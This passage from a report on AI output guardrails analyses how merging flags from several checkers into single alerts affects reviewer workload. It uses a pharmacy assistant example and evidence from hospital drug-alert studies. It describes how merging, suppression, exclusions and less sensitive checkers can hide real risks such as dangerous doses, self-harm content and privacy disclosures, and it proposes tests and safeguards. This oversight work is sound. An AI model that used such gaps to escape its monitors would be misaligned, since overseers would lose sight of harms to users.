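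A few causes can account for a large share of alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, an evaluation at a large teaching hospital, covered 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions. Combinations of the same two kinds of blood thinner produced 49.8% of them. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of all the alerts. False alerts arose partly because the system looked for interactions over too long a period. Shortening that period would help more than presenting the same alerts more neatly.

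If ten customers of the pharmacy assistant get the same wrong dose and each reply triggers three flags, merging the flags within each reply reduces 30 alerts to ten. Merging across replies reduces them to one, although a reviewer still has to find out which customers need a call. Correcting the source document prevents further alerts about that dose.

### Evidence from hospitals

Hospital records show how people respond to alerts, usually as the share they accept. A change in that share can show whether people still act on alerts, but it doesn't measure how long they take or whether they respond correctly.

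Ancker and colleagues analysed how 112 primary care clinicians responded to reminders. A clinician's likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per patient visit, and by 10% with each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders. Clinicians whose share of repeated reminders was above the median accepted 17.0% of reminders, compared with 25.4% for the rest. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference.

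The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders, and 26% of the reminders were repeats. If repeats caused the lower acceptance and the relationship held down to zero repeats, removing every repeat would raise acceptance to about 34%. But low acceptance may instead cause repeats, because a clinician who ignores a reminder will probably see it again at the patient's next visit. The study did not test any change to the alerts, and its repeats came from visits up to a year apart, not from several checkers flagging the same text.

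*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two teaching hospitals that used the same checking service. One hospital displayed the alerts differently according to severity, and the other did not. Staff complied with 29% of alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second.

Staff complied with 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with grading and 34% at the hospital without it, but the hospital with grading used a hard stop that prevented staff from going ahead with the order. Compliance with moderately severe alerts, 29% compared with 10%, is better evidence of how much attention staff paid, though other differences between the hospitals could explain part of that gap.

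Merging can weaken this kind of grading. One of the pharmacy's six flags is critical, but if the six are merged into two alerts and each alert takes the highest severity among its flags, one of the two alerts is critical. If the same happens across the queue, the critical label becomes less useful for deciding what to open first. An operator should check what share of alerts is critical before and after merging.

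*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) tested plain removal at a hospital in Baltimore. It compared the five months before the hospital switched off a whole class of alerts with the five months after:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medication orders | 241,915 | 245,757 |
| Orders with at least one alert | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| Share of those orders that staff cancelled | 5.3% | 7.4% |

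The number of cancelled orders fell from about 3,280 to about 2,910, so the higher cancellation rate may not mean that reviewers paid better attention. The hospital avoided roughly 61 interruptions for each cancellation it lost. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of the lost cancellations would have prevented harm, which the study didn't measure.

The shorter queue also didn't make staff more responsive to other kinds of warning. Among orders with a single alert, acceptance of duplicate-prescription warnings stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

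The same hospital already had a simple form of merging. If an order set off several alerts, they all appeared in one window, in the same font and colour. Staff could override them all or erase the order. The published counts allow a rough comparison of orders with one alert and orders with several:

| Alerts in the window | Orders erased before the change | Orders erased after the change |
|---|---|---|
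| One | 5.8% | 8.0% |
| Several | About 4.3% | About 5.3% |

Staff erased orders less often when a window showed several warnings than when it showed one. This doesn't prove that the shared window reduced attention, because the orders differed and the windows with several warnings may have contained more of the interaction warnings that staff rarely accepted. But there is no sign that grouping warnings made staff take them more seriously.

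The shared window also meant that if a doctor erased an order after an allergy warning and an interaction warning, the researchers couldn't tell which one had mattered, so they analysed orders with single alerts separately. A guardrail's reviewers should be able to record which flags in a merged alert they agree with. Otherwise, the operator can't use the reviewers' decisions to measure or recalibrate individual checkers.

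In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one clinician asked for a single alert once all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spend much of the day thinking about outstanding results. Such an alert would save attention as well as clicks, but it has to wait for the slowest test. Similarly, a reviewer of AI output shouldn't learn of a dangerous dose late because a tone checker is still running.

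Reviews of the wider literature leave the effect on time unclear. *Workload and workflow implications*, a review of decision support in general practice, found ten articles that mentioned alert fatigue, and none reported shorter consultations. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than ten. That study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and observed them at only one point in time. The review also reports that grading alerts and using machine learning to suppress some of them have proved feasible in single-site studies.

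### How far the results apply to AI output

These studies tested different changes and measured different outcomes:

| Study | Change | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCASE | Merging | Reduction in workload |
| Security Copilot trial | AI assistance | People's speed and accuracy |
| *AlertGuardian* | Removal, merging and new rules | Number of alerts, recovery time |
| Ancker and colleagues | None | People's responses |
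| Paterno and colleagues | Grading | People's responses |
| *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* | Removal | People's responses |

Prescribing alerts interrupt doctors during other work. Reviewing alerts is a guardrail reviewer's main task, so removing an alert saves review time but doesn't prevent an interruption. The hospital results may therefore overstate the benefit for AI oversight.

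Merging alerts can save reviewers time because AI output varies, so they have to read each new reply, whereas a doctor can recognise a familiar warning about two drugs at a glance. If a transcript takes five minutes to read and three reviewers each get one flag on it, they spend a total of 15 minutes on reading alone. One reviewer with a merged alert spends five. Merging saves much less time for a reply as short as the pharmacy assistant's, which takes only seconds to read.

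Merging saves less work when people can dispute whether a flag is correct. Cloud engineers can compare alerts with records of actual failures, but a reviewer may have no such record for a flag about bias or tone. A merged alert can also contain several questions. For the dose alert, the reviewer must decide whether the dose is unsafe, whether the pharmacy's documents support it and whether the text encourages self-harm. If each extra question takes 40 seconds instead of 10, the merged alert takes 140 seconds. That is 22% less than three reviewers would need, but 27% more than one reviewer would need for separate alerts spread over the day.

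Merging is therefore most likely to save reviewers time on clear factual errors in long transcripts, especially if the flags would otherwise go to different people. It is least likely to help when the flags on a short reply raise different, disputed questions.

### Measuring the saving

An operator can test whether merging reduces workload by randomly assigning each reply to one of three review queues: separate alerts in order of arrival, separate alerts grouped by reply, or merged alerts. Comparing the second and third queues shows whether merging helps more than grouping alone. Some replies should contain planted faults so that the operator knows what reviewers should find.

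Each reviewer should work with all three queues but never see the same reply twice. Reviewers can differ widely. In Ancker and colleagues' records, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert. If the nurse practitioners had all worked with merged alerts and the physicians with separate ones, merging would have looked far more effective than it was.

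The operator should add up the minutes that all reviewers spend on a reply, including time spent reopening it. Accuracy should be the share of underlying problems that reviewers judge correctly. Measuring it per alert instead would count the same correct decision three times in the separate queue.

The test needs more replies to detect a change in accuracy than a change in review time. The sample sizes here give an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. If the standard deviation of review times is as large as their average, detecting a 20% difference in time between two of the queues takes about 390 replies in each. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% takes about 680 problems in each. A short trial can therefore show that merging saves time before it has enough data to show that reviewers are making more mistakes.

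## Can merging hide a real risk, and how can that be tested?

Merging can hide a real risk because a reviewer who closes a merged alert closes every flag in it, including any they didn't notice. An operator can measure how often this happens by running the same flags through the system with and without merging, and by adding test replies that contain two known problems.

### How a problem disappears

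In the simplest case, the software merges two problems into one alert, as when flag D links the dose to the disclosure. After a pharmacist corrects the dose and closes the alert, nothing about Jane Doe's phone number remains in the queue, and the operator's statistics show one correctly resolved alert.

A correctly merged alert can still hide a serious flag under a mild title. Flags D, E and F belong together, but the software may title the alert after the flag with the highest confidence. That is E, at 0.7, so the alert reads "Unsupported claim", and the reviewer has to open a list to find the self-harm flag. Even if the alert takes F's critical severity, a reviewer who sees "Critical: unsupported claim" may think the rating is a mistake. If the software averages the flags' scores, the alert may also appear lower in the queue.

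Systems that merge flags over time can treat a new event as a repeat of an old one. Google's *Configure alert suppression*, a guide to one of its security products, describes "throttling", which suppresses repeated detections of the same activity. Suppose the pharmacy groups all phone number disclosures into one alert. The assistant reveals Jane Doe's number on Monday and another customer's on Wednesday. The system merges the second flag into the first as a repeat, so the privacy officer calls Jane Doe but never learns that the other customer's number was disclosed too.

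Merging can also show a problem only to the wrong person. An alert that contains both the dose and the disclosed phone number goes to a pharmacist, because the dose is more serious. The pharmacist may well see the phone number and assume that the privacy officer has a separate alert.

Merging can also discard evidence. If the software keeps only the strongest flag, the reviewer doesn't know how many checkers agreed. Suppose pharmacists confirmed 30% of past dose alerts with one flag and 80% of those with three. A pharmacist who can't see the number of flags may treat an alert with three flags like an alert with one. Checkers often make the same mistakes, so the operator has to measure these percentages on its own alerts.

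### Are frequently dismissed alerts safe to hide?

An operator might try to shorten the queue by hiding the alerts that reviewers dismiss most often. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2008) examined this idea at a hospital in Rotterdam, where staff overrode 1,963 drug interaction alerts of 86 kinds in one month. The team chose 24 kinds that made up 72% of these overrides and asked 18 doctors and six pharmacists which of them the hospital could safely turn off for everyone.

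The doctors didn't unanimously agree to remove any of the alerts. The most popular candidate for removal got 13 of 24 votes, and six doctors wanted to keep every alert.

The number of overrides was a poor guide to danger. Staff had overridden an alert about combining drugs that can each disturb the heart's rhythm 154 times, the third-highest count, yet nobody wanted to turn it off. An alert about taking potassium with a diuretic that makes the body retain it had the highest official rating for seriousness, but 11 of the 24 would have turned it off. Internists and cardiologists often argued they measured potassium anyway. The surgeons admitted they didn't do so regularly, and wanted to keep the alert.

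Across the 24 kinds of alert, the more often staff had overridden an alert, the more respondents wanted to turn it off (a correlation of 0.44). Van der Sijs and colleagues found no such link with the alert's official seriousness. They also doubted whether some of the reasons given, such as "alert well known", were safe, because prescribing errors often come from distraction rather than ignorance.

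The study collected opinions without turning off any alerts, so it can't show how many patients would have been harmed. But the disagreement about potassium is relevant to guardrails because a flag that one reviewer finds superfluous may be the only warning another reviewer gets. An operator therefore shouldn't use one team's dismissals to decide what other teams see.

Dismissals can also be wrong. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* reviewed 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care and judged 68.2% appropriate. Some of the other 158 put patients at increased risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so the error rate among all clinicians may be lower. Still, if an operator trains merging software on dismissed alerts, the training data will probably include some mistakes.

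### Why hidden risks tend to stay hidden

Security teams have long reduced noise by adding exclusions to their detection rules. An exclusion stops a rule from raising an alert in certain circumstances, such as when a particular backup program reads a protected file. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) tracked these changes over nine years in SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

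Maintainers didn't seem to revisit the riskier exclusions sooner. Of 71 exclusions on rules that were the only ones in the collection to cover some attack technique, 63 (89%) were still in place, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) where other rules covered the same techniques. The difference was not statistically significant.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions go unreviewed because people usually review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents those alerts. A bad merging rule can go unreviewed for a similar reason. It shortens the queue and produces no error message, so nobody has a reason to check it.

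The risk from an exclusion depends on whether an attacker can exploit it. An attacker without special privileges could imitate 64.1% of the file paths named in exclusions by choosing a suitable file name. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers evaded nearly half of the widely used rules they targeted in a live company network. But the SigmaHQ analysis is based on the text of the rules and doesn't identify any real attack that an exclusion concealed. Only one author checked the method used to find new exclusions, and about 17% of the changes it identified were something else.

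Tests of grouping software show more directly that merging can hide real problems. One group of crashes in the *GPTrace* tests could have hidden seven bugs from a developer, and both grouping methods in the *AlertGuardian* tests lost critical alerts. Neither set of tests involved several checkers on the same text, so the results show how merging can hide problems but not how often this would happen in a guardrail.

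### Merging compared with a quieter checker

An operator can also shorten the queue by setting a checker to raise fewer flags. This can lose more information than merging does, because no one can recover a flag that the checker never raised.

In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham (2026) trained a checker that reads replies while a model is still writing them. They relabelled 19,033 borderline replies in the training data as safe, which halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 percentage points. The new data included no matching unsafe replies, and the checker seemed to have learned that entire topics were safe.

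Consider the checker from the start of this report that examines 1,000 replies, 20 of them with a dangerous dose. The same changes would have this effect:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 2.5% |
| Recall | 90% | 73% |
| False alerts | 49 | About 25 |
| Dangerous doses found | 18 | About 15 |
| Precision | 27% | 37% |

A manager who tracked only precision and the number of alerts would call this an improvement, even though the checker now misses five dangerous doses instead of two.

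Merging doesn't change which replies get flagged. If the software wrongly merges the phone number into the dose alert, flags A, B and C still exist, and the operator can find them later by running the old flags through the corrected software. To find flags lost by making a checker less sensitive, the operator would have to rerun the checker's earlier version on the stored replies, if both still exist.

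A checker can raise fewer false alarms without losing recall. Lenin and colleagues later trained their checker on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt, with similar wording and length. On six test sets, false positives fell from 1,465 to 912, while the average F1 rose from 72.8% to 83.6%. These are the developer's own results, and the team built the new training data partly from the checker's errors on the same six test sets. The final version still missed about 30% of the harmful replies in one of those sets. Operators who reduce false alarms should therefore measure recall as well.

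### Safeguards

The most important safeguard is to keep a record of every original flag, score and reason. Without it, a reviewer can't undo a wrong merge, and the operator can't test a new merging rule on old cases. Microsoft's *INF 159*, guidance for its cloud security service, says that suppressed alerts remain in the log for later review.

The alert itself should show every distinct category, because reviewers who don't open the full record will miss any category listed only there. The title should come from the most severe flag. For the dose alert, it could read "Possible self-harm instructions (0.3), dangerous dose (0.7), three checkers", which also preserves the number of checkers that agreed. To prevent reviewers from closing an alert after dealing with only one problem, the system can first ask for a decision on each category. The extra clicks take a few seconds, so the list of categories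 should be short.

Reviewers should be able to split an alert by moving some of its flags into a new alert with its own severity and owner. A pharmacist who notices the phone number can then pass it to the privacy officer in one step. Each split also gives the operator a pair of flags that a person has labelled as different problems, which helps the operator choose a better merging threshold.

Some categories should never share an alert. A disclosure and a dangerous dose need different experts and different remedies, so merging them has little benefit even if both flags mark the same sentence. The software should check finished groups as well as pairs, because a third flag that overlaps both can pull them into one group. If a group breaks the rule, the software can split it and attach any vague flag, such as D, to both alerts.

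This rule will create some duplicate reviews. If a reply reveals that Jane Doe once attempted suicide, a privacy checker and a self-harm checker may flag the same words, and both the privacy officer and a clinician will read them. The duplication seems acceptable because they would look for different things.

An operator should also limit how long an alert can absorb new flags, so that a new event can't stay hidden in an old alert forever. *Reduce noise and false positives*, a guide from the security software company Elastic, distinguishes exceptions, which permanently prevent certain alerts, from suppression, which holds back duplicates for a set time after the first alert.

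The time limit for merging flags into one alert should run from the first flag. With a 24-hour limit and a fault that occurs every 20 hours, the third flag arrives 40 hours after the first and opens a new alert. If each flag restarted the limit, new flags could be merged into the first alert indefinitely. The limit should be shorter for serious harm, and flags about different customers shouldn't be merged.

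Merging rules also need regular review, since the SigmaHQ record suggests that people rarely revisit such decisions unprompted. Microsoft's *INF 117* recommends that each suppression rule have an owner and a recorded reason, and that operators regularly check suppressed alerts for critical problems. An expiry date would be a stronger safeguard, because the rule would lapse unless someone renewed it.

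### Replaying past flags

An operator can test merging on flags the system has already produced. The flags are run once without merging and once with it, in their original order and timing so that any time limits work as they would in practice. One person then reads each reply with all its flags and lists the distinct problems. A second person, who hasn't seen that list, gets only the merged alerts as reviewers would see them and writes down every problem they notice.

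The main result is the share of distinct problems still visible:

problems named from the merged alerts / problems found from all the flags

This measure counts each problem once, however many flags it has. Purity, which the *GPTrace* tests use and *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) applies to security alerts, gives more weight to problems with more flags. A group with 19 flags about a dose and one about a phone number would have a purity of 95%, but an alert that mentioned only the dose would hide one of the two problems.

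Replaying takes little effort because it needs no new traffic. However, it can reveal only combinations that have already occurred, and many serious ones may be missing from the record.

### Inserting replies with two problems

To cover those combinations, the operator can write replies that contain two known problems and send them through the checkers and the merging software, without showing them to customers. The set should include the cases that are most likely to fail:

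- two problems in one sentence
- two different errors in the same category, such as wrong doses of two medicines
- a mild problem next to a critical one
- a second problem that arrives after a reviewer has closed the first alert
- the same fault affecting two customers

Software that never merged anything would pass all of these tests, so each reply should also have a second version with only one of the problems. The software should merge the repeated flags on that version. For the pharmacy reply, the second version would contain the wrong dose but no name or phone number.

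Lenin and colleagues show why such pairs are useful. The first version of their checker had an average F1 of 72.8% on the six test sets, but when they gave it a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt, it judged both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. It had learned to judge mainly by the prompt, which was hard to tell from the average score.

In an early attempt at creating artificial test cases, Lenin and colleagues used different models to write the safe and unsafe replies. Training on these pairs raised the checker's accuracy on similar pairs to 88%, but improved its average F1 on the six test sets by only 0.16 points. They attribute part of this gap to differences in the models' writing styles, which the checker could use as a shortcut. An operator should therefore have the same person or model write both replies in a pair, and also test the software on real replies.

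The results should separate the checkers' mistakes from those of the merging software. Here is an invented example with 100 replies that contain two problems each:

| Severity | Problems inserted | Flagged by at least one checker | Visible after merging | Share still visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 50 | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| Lower | 150 | 140 | 137 | 98% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 171 | 95% |

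The checkers missed 20 problems, which no change to the merging would fix, and merging hid another nine. Six of those nine were critical, so this software isn't ready for use despite its overall figure of 95%. The operator should find out what the six have in common. If most of them combine self-harm with another category, for example, a rule against merging those categories may help enough to fix this.

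### Checking a random sample

People should also examine a random sample of merged alerts from live use, because the inserted replies contain only problems that someone thought of. For each alert, they should open the source record and read the whole reply. The sample should include alerts that reviewers dismissed, since some dismissals may be mistakes.

A clean sample doesn't prove that merging is safe. If the true rate of alerts that hide a problem is p, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen alerts is:

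(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate is 1%, the chance that a sample of 300 alerts is clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After a clean sample of 300, the operator can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For a clean sample of n alerts, this upper limit is roughly 3/n.

| Alerts examined | Hidden problems found | Highest rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
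| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

In a system with 10,000 merged alerts a month, a rate of 1% would mean that about 100 of them hide a problem.

The calculation also assumes that the examiners notice every hidden problem and that the alerts are independent. If the examiners notice only 80% of the problems, the limit for a clean sample of 300 rises to about 1.2%. If half the sample comes from a single faulty source document, those 150 alerts provide little more information than one, so the operator should spread the sample over several weeks and many kinds of fault.

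Random samples are least informative about rare harms. Suppose one merged alert in 1,000 contains a self-harm flag. A sample of 300 merged alerts has a 74% chance of containing none with that flag, so a clean result would be almost no evidence about whether merging hides self-harm. Finding 300 such alerts by random sampling would require people to examine about 300,000 merged alerts.

Inserting 300 test replies that combine self-harm with another problem takes far less work. If every self-harm problem that the checkers flag stays visible, the operator can be 95% confident that merging hides no more than about 1% of such cases, provided the test replies resemble real ones. Because real cases are rare, people can also check every merged alert with a self-harm flag and add any combination they hadn't thought of to the next set of test replies.
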